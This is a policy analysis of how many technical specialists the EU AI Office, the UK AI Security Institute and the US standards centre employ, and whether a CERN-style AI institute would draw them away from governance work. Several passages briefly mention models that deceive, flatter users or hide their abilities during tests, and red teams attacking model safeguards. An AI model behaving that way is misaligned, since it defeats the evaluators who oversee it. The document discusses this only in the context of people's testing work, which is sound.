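The Commission told the European Parliament in a 2026 reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of the office's staff do not work on enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible for compliance and safety had 71 people just before the office gained its full powers over general-purpose models in August 2026.

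If the budget allows, the Commission hopes to add about 40 people to those units in 2027, bringing the total to about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that the units needed at least 200 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, but they do not replace full-time investigators.

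Published figures for the UK institute's size range from about 100 to 250. AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advert that closed in April 2026, put its staff at around 250. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May, and AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a June job advert, gave a figure of about 200. The newspaper may have counted only technical staff, since the June advert mentions over 100 of them. The drop from 250 to 200 could mean that people left, or that the institute counted contractors or borrowed civil servants differently. The figures for technical staff are more consistent. The institute had about 90 in August 2025, and DSIT, the ministry that runs it, also reports growth to over 100.

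The US government publishes no staff count for its counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the UK institute had more than three times as many staff in mid-2026. The American centre therefore had at most 66 staff if the UK institute had 200, or at most 83 if it had 250.

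| Body | Staff | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, total | Over 140 | Commission's reply to Parliament, 2026 |
| EU AI Office, two enforcement units | 71 | Politis, summer 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, total | About 200 | Its own job advert, June 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical | Over 100 | Same advert |
| US centre, total | Probably under 85 | Calculated from Transformer's comparison, mid-2026 |

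The estimate of 200 technical specialists comes from adding the UK's technical staff, a few dozen in Brussels and perhaps 50 in Washington. It could easily be wrong by 50. Even so, if ten of these people left for the same new employer, the three bodies would lose around 5% of their technical capacity.

The best-known global estimate is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He listed organisations, estimated how many people worked on AI safety at each, and arrived at about 600 people in technical research and 500 in governance and other non-technical work. His method misses many people who work on safety for only part of their time, or at organisations he didn't list. The estimate is also more than a year old, and it counts campaigners together with people who can write technical standards.

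### Vacancies and turnover

The AI Office has had trouble filling important posts. Applications for its chief scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following September, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office's safety unit also had no head at the time. By the end of July 2026, the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as scientific adviser.

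In autumn 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. The Commission's later figure of "more than 140" suggests that the office missed that target. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a further plan to hire 53 staff, partly to centralise enforcement.

Some of the delay comes from the Commission's own rules. Candidates for the 2027 posts must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. They register in a database and wait for a suitable vacancy, and may then have to take a computer-based test and attend an interview. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. An informal wish to balance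 nationalities slows recruitment further.

The Washington centre's leadership has been especially unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many people blamed his removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

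The American centre's small size is poor evidence of a shortage of experts, because more applicants would not have helped while it had no open posts. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated at the end of September, listed all six of its teams as "not hiring at this time." The centre had about $15 million for the year, including a loan, while the Institute for Progress estimates that it needs $84 million to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it.

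Security clearances can also delay hiring. CISA, the agency that protects American infrastructure from cyberattacks, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The UK institute avoids some of this delay by requiring only a basic check before most red team recruits start. But for the deputy director's post, it considered only people who already had a higher clearance.

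None of the three bodies publishes an annual turnover rate. Staff who move between governments strengthen one team and weaken the other. Transformer found at least two people who moved from the AI Office to the UK institute in 2025, and one researcher had earlier gone the other way.

### How public pay compares with company pay

| Employer | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, posts advertised by autumn 2025 | $55,000–$120,000, with low taxes |
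| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff, 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, director, 2026 | £100,000–£162,500 |
| US government, top of the ordinary federal scale, 2025 | $195,200 |
| Leading AI companies, technical staff | Can exceed $1 million |

At the May 2026 exchange rate, the UK's top technical salary of £145,000 was worth about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the American scale. A researcher with a $1 million offer would give up about four-fifths of it to work for either government. Company packages often include shares as well, so the eventual gap may be larger or smaller.

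The UK institute can pay this much because it adds an allowance to the normal civil service salary. Someone at the top technical level gets a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. The employer's pension contribution, 28.97% of the base salary, is worth another £21,600. The Commission's pay scales leave much less room to top up salaries. The Institute for Progress thinks the US centre would have to use special legal powers to pay senior researchers more than the ordinary maximum.

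Lawfare reported in 2025 that Lynne Parker, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, had also warned of a shortage, as private laboratories lured experts away with much higher wages. But the UK has built a technical team of over 100 without matching those wages. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a "tour of duty". They get to test models before release, publish research and advise ministers. The UK government can also hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs, which Brussels and Washington cannot do.

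Conflict-of-interest rules can cost recruits more than a lower salary does. Ian Hogarth, now the institute's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times expected it to reach $900 billion soon. Few people have that much to lose, but thousands of employees at AI companies own some shares. A government that tests those companies' models can't easily let recruits keep their shares.

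The AI Office's location is another disadvantage. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that in-demand European experts often move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Higher salaries would help, but the office would still have to choose from a small group of people who have the right passport and want to live in Brussels.

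### Where could more experts come from?

Training programmes help newcomers enter the field. MATS pairs trainees with experienced safety researchers, and the Horizon Fellowship places technical experts in American government offices. The UK institute's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams. These efforts should eventually produce more people who understand advanced models, but most of the money pays for safety research, and the people trained may prefer to stay in research or join a company.

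The US centre still has one small way to bring people in, through its Applied Systems team's part in a National Academies research associateship programme, which has application rounds in February and August. The Institute for Progress also suggests creating a foundation that could raise private money for fellowships, or borrowing staff from other agencies, though it considers borrowed staff a stopgap that could not fill even a minimal version of the centre.

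Fellowships are less useful for senior posts. A good programmer may learn to run existing tests in a few months, but deciding whether a model hid its abilities during a test takes much more experience. Governments can hire people with some of that experience from other fields. Many of the AI Office's safety staff come from cybersecurity, and the UK institute hired its interim director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Cybersecurity is a far larger profession than AI safety, so hiring from it may be the quickest way to enlarge teams that test models for hacking skills.

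Some experienced people also left AI companies in 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then urged safety-minded staff to do the same.

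If 20 people like these joined the UK institute, its technical staff would grow by almost a fifth. But they might instead join a university, found a company or go to a nonprofit such as METR. There are no public figures on how many have left over safety or where they went. Burns had left Anthropic before he was chosen to lead the US centre, but the government lost him within a week.

### Could AI do the work instead?

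AI agents can already do part of a safety researcher's job. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that worked on ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

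Each of those failures came with a way to measure it, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. Some government testing works similarly. A red team can often tell at once whether an attack has made a model give a forbidden answer, which is why the UK institute already automates many of its attacks. AI could also read the hundreds of pages of reasoning a model may produce in a test and pick out the passages a person should check.

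Judging which research is worth doing is harder to automate. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about 4% of the time, so even the best result is only weak evidence that models can beat chance. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored close to chance and one below it.

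Research proposals differ from regulatory decisions, and even experts would disagree with the TASTE labels almost a quarter of the time. But regulators face similar questions. They have to decide which risks to test first, whether a company's evidence is good enough, and whether an odd result is a real danger or a fault in the test. They also won't quickly get a score that shows whether they were right.

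A regulator that used AI for this would also have to decide whose AI to trust. If it used a company's model to examine that same model, any fault might affect the examination too. It could use a competitor's model, but the competitor would have an interest in the result. Fines under the AI Act can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and a human official will have to be able to explain such a fine in court.

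AI will probably save the most time on work that governments can already staff. For example, current models can help the AI Office's paralegals organise evidence, track deadlines and draft correspondence. Testing teams will also benefit, because one expert can supervise many automated experiments. But companies use the same tools to build new models faster, so the number of models to test may grow as quickly as the testers' output.

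### Which specialists are scarce?

The clearest shortage is of people who have worked directly with large models and can design a convincing test. Those who also know about biology, cyberattacks or chip security are probably scarcer still. Governments also struggle to find senior technical leaders, as the long search for the AI Office's scientific adviser showed. These are the specialists a new research institute would most want.

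There is no similar evidence of a shortage of lawyers, paralegals or project managers. Regulators may still have too few of them, but that is mainly because governments have not funded enough posts. National authorities could also retrain product safety inspectors for many of the simpler checks under the AI Act.

For the other tasks, there is too little information to say how scarce experts are. No government has published how many people it has tracking AI chips, and treaty verification has no workforce because no such treaty exists. Governments rarely count technical advisers to negotiators separately from other diplomats or civil servants. Even for model testing, the evidence is mostly job adverts and interviews. CERN reports how many people apply for its jobs and how many it hires. If the AI Office and the testing institutes did the same, it would be much easier to tell a lack of qualified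 applicants from a lack of money or slow recruitment.

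## Would a CERN-style institute take experts from governance work?

A CERN-style institute would take some experts from governance work, and how many would depend mostly on the kind of institute. A network like ELAI, whose scientists stay at their universities, would hardly affect regulators. An institute with a few hundred well-paid staff who study and test advanced models could take a large share of the roughly 200 technical specialists at the main public bodies in the EU, the UK and the US. Governments could replace many of them in time and later hire people the institute had trained. Nobody has measured these effects, so the evidence comes from job offers, other public employers and CERN's history.

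### Three different losses

People who say that a CERN for AI would divert effort may have quite different losses in mind:

| What is lost | Who loses it | Who has argued this |
|---|---|---|
| Governance staff | Regulators, government testing teams, standards bodies | Few people in print |
| Safety researchers who work beside the developers | AI companies | Ho and colleagues, Chatham House |
| Political attention | Regulation and treaties | Chatham House, *A CERN for AI is a distraction* |

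If a researcher leaves Anthropic for the institute, the company loses an expert but no government does. Regulation may suffer even without any hiring if ministers spend a summit arguing about where to put the laboratory, since that leaves less time for regulation.

Ho and colleagues worry that their AI Safety Project could draw safety researchers away from AI companies. They list this as one of the project's two main challenges, along with access to models. Safety researchers may do better work close to the engineers who build a model, because they understand the system and how it was developed. The company also needs enough safety expertise of its own. In his Chatham House essay, Elliot Jones adds that researchers who moved further away would find it harder to monitor risks on the ground.

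This loss looks a little less serious than it did in 2023. Ho and colleagues expected the problem to shrink if safety became a separate profession from research and development, and the outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI are a step in that direction. But six visiting evaluators can't replace a company's own safety team, which can raise objections while engineers are still planning a training run. Some safety staff have also left companies even though there was no institute to join, and an institute that hired people who had already decided to leave would not add to a company's losses.

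It is also uncertain how much research would speed up if safety researchers worked together. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023) for the Institute for Law & AI, cites two critics, Kaushik and Korda, who think a Manhattan Project for AI safety would be infeasible because the original project had a single goal, while AI safety researchers disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

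Jones worries that technical fixes to models, such as better ways of learning from human feedback, could distract governments from regulation, accountability and public engagement, and that inflated hopes for the institute could backfire. But he doesn't think governments must choose between an institute and laws, treaties and standards bodies, since it could complement them. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* is more critical, arguing that weak enforcement and a lack of political will are the main obstacles to AI safety, so more research would address the wrong problem. Frazier disagrees, and criticises the EU's AI Act for neglecting research on AI's risks.

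Europe has recently tried to do both, by giving the AI Office new powers and by founding EFAI. But the Commission will hire about 40 more enforcement staff in 2027 only if the budget allows. Even at the top of the pay range it advertised in 2025, their salaries would total less than $5 million a year, while EFAI starts with over €1 billion. Europe can easily afford both, but ministers may think that announcing a laboratory is enough to deal with AI.

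The argument that such an institute would take governance staff is harder to find. Maas and Villalobos cover 49 proposals for new AI institutions and report "few sustained critiques" of joint research. The only staffing objection they mention is the one about companies. Times Higher Education reports that EU countries might fear a central hub would undercut their national AI strategies, but this related concern is more about research than regulation. CLAIRE's answer was to make placements at the hub temporary.

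### Four premises

The argument that an institute would weaken governance work depends on four premises:

1. Few people can do the work.
2. The institute would want to hire the same people.
3. They would accept its offers.
4. Governments could not replace them soon.

**Few people can design a convincing test of an advanced model.** There is no similar evidence that lawyers or project managers are scarce. Governments have only a small number of these testers, but an institute wouldn't necessarily take many of them, because it could also recruit from companies, universities and nonprofits. Far more people work on machine learning than on AI safety, and a good engineer with no safety experience might suit the institute well after some training.

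Whether the institute would want the same people as governance bodies depends on its research. EFAI's reported priorities include robots and world models, and experience of investigating companies under the AI Act is of little use for either. Ho and colleagues want their Safety Project to develop model evaluations and methods for attacking a model's safeguards, which is the work government testing teams do. Many of the proposed European developer's 3,000 staff would build models or run data centres, but its governance unit would need people who can assess models.

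The overlap is probably greatest among leading scientists. The Centre for Future Generations expects well-known scientists, such as Geoffrey Irving at the UK institute and Paul Christiano at the American one, to attract other technical staff. If that is right, a government that lost its best-known scientist to the new institute might also lose people who had joined to work with them.

**Governance experts would accept the institute's offers.** Jones thinks a public institute would need to offer incentives that compete with those in private industry. An institute that paid enough to attract people from AI companies would also outbid every government. Juijn and colleagues assumed an average of €500,000 per person, about three times the UK institute's top technical salary, although their figure may include pensions and other employer costs.

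The people who were most willing to refuse a company's money might be the easiest for a CERN-style institute to recruit. Many of the UK institute's staff have already turned down much larger offers from companies, but a public institute could offer them a similar mission at a higher salary.

Governments can offer experts influence that a CERN-style institute can't. The AI Office can demand information from a company and fine it, and the UK institute's staff advise ministers. Someone who wants to use that influence has a good reason to stay. But the AI Office's contracts for new technical staff last six years at most, so these people will eventually need another job, and a nearby CERN-style institute would be an obvious choice.

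**Governments could not soon replace experts who left.** The three main public bodies differ greatly in their ability to hire. The UK institute's technical team has kept growing. The AI Office has struggled to fill senior posts, and the US centre, which had stopped hiring, might not have replaced anyone who left. Even when a government fills a post quickly, the new hire may need a year or more to become as useful as their predecessor.

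All four premises are plausible for senior people who test advanced models, if the institute does safety research with its own permanent staff. For most other governance workers, at least one premise fails. For example, an institute is unlikely to want a customs officer who tracks chips, and if it hired a competition lawyer, the AI Office could probably find another.

### An illustrative calculation

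The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the premises work together and which of them matter most.

Suppose an institute hires 300 people when it opens. A fifth of them, or 60 people, come from governance posts, and governments soon replace half of those. The number of posts left empty is:

*300 hires × 1/5 from governance × 1/2 not replaced = 30 posts*

Now suppose that ten of the institute's staff move into governance work each year. Governments would make good the loss in three years:

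*30 posts ÷ 10 people a year = 3 years*

Making up the lost work takes longer than filling the posts. If the number of empty posts falls steadily from 30 to zero over three years, an average of 15 are empty during that time, so governments lose 45 person-years of work. If ten people a year kept arriving after that and governments created new posts for them, the extra staff would need another three years to make up the loss.

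Most kinds of institute would probably draw less than a fifth of their recruits from governance. If a fifth did come from governance, and all 60 of those people left the three main public bodies, those bodies would lose about 30% of their technical specialists. An institute could reach 60 more easily by also hiring from standards bodies and national regulators. If only one in twenty recruits came from governance, 15 people would leave, seven or eight posts would stay empty, and governments would recover in less than a year.

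Ten people a year could plausibly move from the institute to governance work if it uses fixed-term contracts. With five-year contracts, about 60 of its 300 staff would leave each year, and only one in six of them would need to choose governance work. Far fewer would leave if contracts were permanent. Governments would also need open posts and quick hiring, which the US centre and the AI Office have lacked.

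The calculation leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Some of the 60 would have left for a company anyway. If ten would have, the institute would be responsible for 25 empty posts instead of 30. But companies that lose safety researchers to the institute will look for replacements, and some may come from governments. If the institute hired 80 people from company safety teams and the companies filled a tenth of those jobs with government testers, governments would lose another eight specialists.

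Replacements also have to come from outside governance work. If the AI Office fills a post with someone from the UK institute, the vacancy moves from Brussels to London.

Small specialties recover much more slowly. Suppose only 50 people in governance posts can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If 15 of the 60 recruits came from this group and governments could replace only five, 10 of the 50 posts would stay empty. If one of the ten people who moved into governance each year had this specialty, filling those posts would take ten years, though the total number of governance experts could recover long before then.

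A monopoly institute could make the loss permanent if it used non-compete clauses like MAGIC's to keep former staff out of government testing. If such a clause lasted two years, all 30 posts would stay empty until it expired. Governments would take five years in all to recover and would lose 105 years of work instead of 45. If the clause never expired, governments could fill the posts only with people from elsewhere.

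| Case | People who leave governance | Posts left empty | Staff who move into governance each year | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 60 | 30 | 10 | 3 years |
| One recruit in twenty from governance | 15 | 7 or 8 | 10 | Under 1 year |
| Specialty of 50 people | 15 | 10 | 1 | 10 years |
| Monopoly, two-year non-compete clause | 60 | 30 | None for two years, then 10 | 5 years |
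| Monopoly, permanent non-compete clause | 60 | 30 | None | Never by this route |

A monopoly would also create more governance work, because governments would need inspectors to enforce it. But the ban on large training runs would put many company researchers out of work, and governments could hire some of them as inspectors. A monopoly might therefore begin with more available experts than a shared institute would. Its members would still have to recruit inspectors before the institute hired all the best candidates.

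### Could an institute add more experts than it takes?

Supporters argue that an institute would increase the number of experts instead of just moving them around. Jones writes that it could give academics and students an alternative to a career at a big technology company, and could involve researchers from countries with little computing power. He quotes Holger Hoos, who hopes a CERN for AI would be a "beacon" for talent from all over the world. The Centre for Future Generations says an institute would give talented people a reason to work in Europe, and expects the public sector to benefit as well as companies.

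Suppose a new machine learning graduate joins the institute instead of OpenAI, spends four years learning to test models, and then applies to the AI Office. She owns no shares in a company that the office regulates, so conflict-of-interest rules don't require her to give anything up. She also takes a smaller pay cut than someone leaving OpenAI would. Even if she stays at the institute, she can publish what she learns and advise governments without working for a company that sells AI models.

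In the main example, 240 of the 300 recruits come from outside governance. If 40 of those 240 would otherwise have joined AI companies, the institute keeps more experts out of the companies than the 30 that governments are missing. But the institute's researchers don't do the same work as the missing government experts. A researcher may discover a new way that models deceive their testers, but somebody at the AI Office still has to decide whether a particular company has broken the law.

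The benefits would also arrive later than the losses. An institute that wants to produce results quickly will hire experienced people first, and the graduates it trains will need several years before they can fill the jobs those people left. Governments would be short of experts during those years, while companies continued to release new models.

In *Physics Today* (2004), the historian John Krige writes that CERN's founders also hoped to reverse the brain drain to the United States, and that the first Director-General, Felix Bloch, personified this hope. Bloch, a Nobel laureate at Stanford with Swiss and American citizenship, stayed for only a year. Kowarski, in *CERN's First Director-General, 1954-1955*, explains that Bloch had agreed to come if a deputy took over most of the administration. The expected deputy did not take the job, and Bloch wanted to continue his own research.

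CERN's founders eventually got what they wanted. In a 2004 interview that CERN has republished, François de Rose, a French diplomat who helped create the laboratory, called it an extraordinary turnaround that Americans now came to Europe to use its machines. This suggests that equipment attracts scientists more reliably than a famous director does. An AI institute would have to keep buying new chips to attract them in the same way.

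### Did CERN drain national laboratories?

Many European physicists feared that a big joint laboratory would take all the available money and drain their own laboratories. De Rose told his interviewer that he had toured European capitals in 1949 with the physicist Francis Perrin to find support for such a laboratory. In the American Institute of Physics' *Lew Kowarski* (1971), Kowarski, who later worked at CERN, remembered this fear as the prevailing feeling in Europe. He said that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie sincerely worried about French science, though Joliot-Curie's position also suited the Communist Party, which opposed such European projects.

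De Rose (2014) gave a milder account in *Origins*, ten years after the interview. He says that leading physicists in Italy, Denmark and Switzerland welcomed the idea and that the reception was cooler in other capitals. He also dates the tour to early 1950. The fear was clearly real, but it may have been less widespread than Kowarski thought.

According to de Rose, the scientists were wrong, because governments increased their spending on research as soon as CERN began to ask for money. He was not a neutral observer, since he had been president of CERN's Council. His evidence is also about funding, and a laboratory can lose its best people even while its budget grows.

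CERN took few researchers at first. Kowarski estimates that it had about a hundred provisional staff in the spring of 1954, including engineers, technicians, office workers and a few physicists. The physicists had put their own research aside to help build machines they would later use. CERN also paid some physicists to work at existing centres. Most of its future experimenters were in Liverpool and Uppsala, and most of its theorists were in Copenhagen.

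Bloch wanted to bring all the physicists together in Geneva. Kowarski imagines a physicist in Paris or Hamburg who would rather stay at home and get data from CERN, as an oceanographer uses a dredging ship. Bloch would not accept this arrangement, and the theorists gradually moved from Copenhagen to Geneva. By 1958 a new Nordic institute was ready to replace them in Copenhagen. CERN's user system later let physicists stay at their home institutions and use CERN for data, as Bloch had refused to allow.

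Britain responded to the threat by building more research facilities at home. Marshall's *Introducing the Harwell Heritage Project* describes a fear in the mid-1950s that British scientists would leave for American laboratories or CERN. In 1956 John Cockcroft, who ran the atomic research centre at Harwell, proposed a national institute with machines that no single university could afford. The government announced the institute in February 1957. Its first large accelerator, Nimrod, reached full energy in August 1963 and ran until 1978. West Germany also founded a national accelerator laboratory, DESY, in 1959.

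Harwell did lose one of its best accelerator designers when John Adams left for CERN in 1953. He led the construction of CERN's first big machine, then returned to Britain around 1960 to run Culham, the new national laboratory for fusion research. He brought back experience that he could not have gained at home. Britain later lost him to CERN again, where Martin-Haugh, in *A history of particle and nuclear physics at Harwell and RAL*, lists him as a Director-General from 1971. One career proves little, but it shows that an expert who joins an international laboratory may return to a senior national post.

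Two decades after CERN opened, Britain was still spending heavily on its own facilities. Europhysics News (1976) reports over £35 million for central facilities, most of them in national laboratories, and over £30 million for access to international ones, including CERN. These figures are a poor measure of particle physics alone, because they also cover telescopes and other equipment, and the national total includes support for British experiments at CERN. But British physics had clearly not collapsed.

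National accelerators eventually closed. In February 1978 the minister Shirley Williams told Parliament that the particle physics accelerator at Daresbury had shut and that Nimrod would soon follow (Hansard, 1978). She cited the availability of international facilities as one reason and said the closures would free money for other research. The laboratory that had housed Nimrod survived and reused parts of the machine in a new neutron source, which opened in 1985.

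So the physicists who feared CERN were wrong about the first twenty years and partly right about the next ten. This history offers only limited reassurance about AI governance. CERN could take over from a national accelerator because it offered physicists a better machine for the same kind of research, but an AI institute could not take over from the AI Office, which enforces a law. If the office lost its specialists, the AI Act would still apply, but fewer people could check whether companies obeyed it.

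Britain also had time to respond. More than six years passed between the announcement of Cockcroft's institute and the day Nimrod reached full energy. A government that took that long to rebuild a testing team would miss several generations of AI models.

### Where did government AI institutes find their staff?

A new public body can recruit from outside governance work, as the UK and US institutes have done. Irving joined the UK institute after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Christiano joined the US institute after working at OpenAI and founding a nonprofit research group. The UK institute and the AI Office have also hired senior staff from GCHQ and Oxford. Some of these appointments may have weakened safety work at companies or nonprofits, but none of them took a tester from another government.

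A little direct evidence comes from people moving between governments. The UK institute pays more than the AI Office and does more research, so it is probably the closest existing equivalent to a well-funded international institute. Transformer found two people who moved there from the AI Office in 2025, less than 2% of the office's staff, although it may have missed others. Both still worked for a government after moving, which they might not have done if they had joined a research institute.

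These examples probably make recruitment look less harmful than it would be now. When the UK set up its institute in 2023, governments employed hardly anyone who tested advanced models, so the institute had to recruit from elsewhere. An institute that opened in 2027 would find about 200 suitable people already working for governments, and it could offer most of them a large pay rise.

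## Can an institute be staffed without weakening governance work?

A shared institute could probably hire 300 people without lasting harm to governance work if it took few of them from governments and trained other people to work in government. Physics and biology laboratories have tried most of the methods it would need, but they used them to share scientists with universities and companies, so there is little evidence that the methods would work for regulators. A monopoly institute could use very few of these methods.

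### Dual appointments

In a dual appointment, one person holds posts at the institute and at another employer. Ho and colleagues suggest offering dual appointments, or advisory roles, to safety researchers at AI companies. A researcher might work three days a week at Anthropic and two at the institute. The company would keep some of her time, and she would stay close to the engineers who build its models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, repeat the suggestion. They worry that without such roles, companies might do less safety research because an international project was doing it for them.

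Both papers mention the idea briefly, and only for company staff. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) supports joint posts between universities and companies as a way to spread knowledge and give young researchers more career options.

A dual appointment reduces the first employer's loss but doesn't remove it. If ten testers each gave the institute half their time, their governments would lose the equivalent of five full-time testers. Dual appointments suit research and advice better than legal investigations, which may need someone's full attention for months.

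### Working for a regulator and a developer

Suppose a specialist at the EU's AI Office also worked two days a week for a public frontier developer. The AI Act would apply to the developer's models, so she might have to investigate her own colleagues. She would also see confidential information that the AI Office had demanded from the developer's competitors. Even if she never misused it, those companies would have good reason to object.

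The AI Office could keep an employee it shares with a developer away from any case involving that developer or its competitors. But that would exclude her from work on nearly every frontier model, which is where the office most needs her. A regulator should therefore not share staff with an institute that builds such models. It could let people move from one to the other after a waiting period, though an official who hopes for a job at the institute may already be lenient towards it.

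The conflict is smaller at a safety institute that only studies other people's models, but it doesn't disappear. The institute would need companies' permission to examine their models. Seger and colleagues warn of "independence by permissions", where outside researchers do good independent work but can study only what the developer chooses to show them. If a dual appointee recommended a fine against a company, her colleagues at the institute might lose access to its models. Seger and colleagues suggest that a body representing several interests could decide which researchers get access. This would make it harder for a company to retaliate.

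### Secondments

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organisation for a fixed time. A right to return guarantees that person a job with the original employer afterwards. The closest precedent in AI governance is a 2024 agreement between the British and American AI safety institutes to explore exchanging staff, described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). An exchange is easier for both institutes than a loan, because each receives an expert for each one it sends. The paper also suggests that government institutes could specialise, with one concentrating on interpretability and another on biological risks. They would then compete less for the same few people.

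Particle physicists have more experience with secondments. *SMARTHEP* (2026) describes a network that trained doctoral students in high-speed data analysis, both for the LHC and for industry. Students spent several months with a supervisor at another member of the network. One student, employed by the company Verizon Connect, was seconded to a university group. Physics jargon slowed newcomers down, but both sides used the same standard machine learning software, which helped.

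The network lists a possible "hiring pipeline" for its industrial partners as a benefit, but a regulator that lent staff to an institute would risk losing them this way. If the UK's AI Security Institute lent its best tester for a year, the new institute would find out how good she was and could offer her far more money to stay. She could accept even if she had a right to return to her old job.

The institute could promise not to recruit secondees for a year after they went home, although this would limit their freedom to change jobs. It could also pay for temporary replacements, but governments might not find any for senior testers. At the AI Office, a year away would count towards the six-year limit for new technical staff unless the Commission agreed to exclude it.

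### Visitors who keep their jobs

CERN has several times as many users as staff, and the users' home institutions keep paying them. EMBL, the European biology laboratory, receives 650 to 700 scientific visitors a year. It also offers outside scientists sabbatical fellowships, usually for three months to a year, to try new methods and rethink their research.

Government testers could also use the institute. Suppose a team in London suspects that a model hides some of its abilities during tests. Two of its members could spend a month at the institute, run experiments on its chips and take the results home. Their government would lose them for that month but gain access to computing power it could not otherwise afford.

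This costs the institute little beyond computing time, desks and some travel. It works badly for large training runs and secret projects, which need a dedicated team.

### EMBL's nine-year rule

EMBL requires most of its scientists to leave within nine years. According to EMBL's *Group leader recruitment*, a new group leader gets a five-year contract, which can be extended to nine years if the laboratory's scientific advisers give a favourable review. Ewan Birney writes that the rule brings in fresh ideas and encourages scientists to spread their expertise. He joined EMBL around the turn of the millennium and still leads a research group there, so the rule has exceptions. EMBL's *People, Processes, and Places* (2023) adds that turnover makes room for new fields of research and gives member states trained people.

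CERN instead lets its fixed-term staff compete for permanent posts, partly to keep the best of them, according to a CERN policy paper. This makes sense for a laboratory that runs the same accelerator for decades. But if an AI institute permanently kept its best testers, governments could hire only those it let go.

Most people who leave EMBL stay in its member states. EMBL's *Integrating European Life Sciences* says that 20% of personnel leave each year and that nearly 81% of them go on to work in member states. One edition of EMBL's *annual report* says that 82.5% of alumni live in member or associate member states. Some people eventually return to EMBL. Anthony Hyman, who led a group there from 1993 to 1999 and became a founding director of a Max Planck institute in Dresden, was later appointed EMBL's director general, according to Science|Business' *Anthony Hyman appointed EMBL director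 general*.

Very few seem to go into government. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* traced 2,284 people who finished a doctorate or postdoctoral post there between 1997 and 2020:

| Job in 2021 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 1,263 | 55.3% |
| Science-related work outside research | 349 | 15.3% |
| Research in industry | 332 | 14.5% |
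| Work unrelated to science | 91 | 4.0% |
| Unknown | 249 | 10.9% |

Only 12 of the trainees in the study worked in regulatory affairs and two in science policy or government affairs, together 0.6% of the total. Even that may overstate the share in governance work, because people in regulatory affairs often work for companies that need a product approved. The study doesn't cover group leaders, who may choose differently when they leave under the nine-year rule.

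If 60 people a year left an AI institute and 0.6% of them chose governance, governments would gain about one expert every three years, compared with the ten a year assumed in the earlier illustration. An AI institute would surely do better than EMBL, since testing models is much closer to a regulator's work than most molecular biology is. But a time limit only makes people leave, and governments still have to offer them jobs they want.

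Fixed terms are also hard on staff. Germany used to make researchers on temporary contracts leave public institutions after 12 years, including time spent on a doctorate. Sinha's *Germany amends research contract limits* reports that parliament relaxed the rule after scientists had long complained that it hurt mid-level careers. Nine years is also a long time in AI, and someone hired in 2027 could stay until 2036. A five-year limit would release people sooner, but the institute would find it harder to compete with companies that offer permanent jobs.

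### New people from other fields

An institute could set a target for recruiting people who don't already work in governance. EMBL planned something similar to recruit more physicists, engineers and mathematicians. It planned to advertise where they look for jobs, attend their careers fairs, and offer traineeships and hackathons. An AI institute could do the same for cybersecurity specialists and statisticians.

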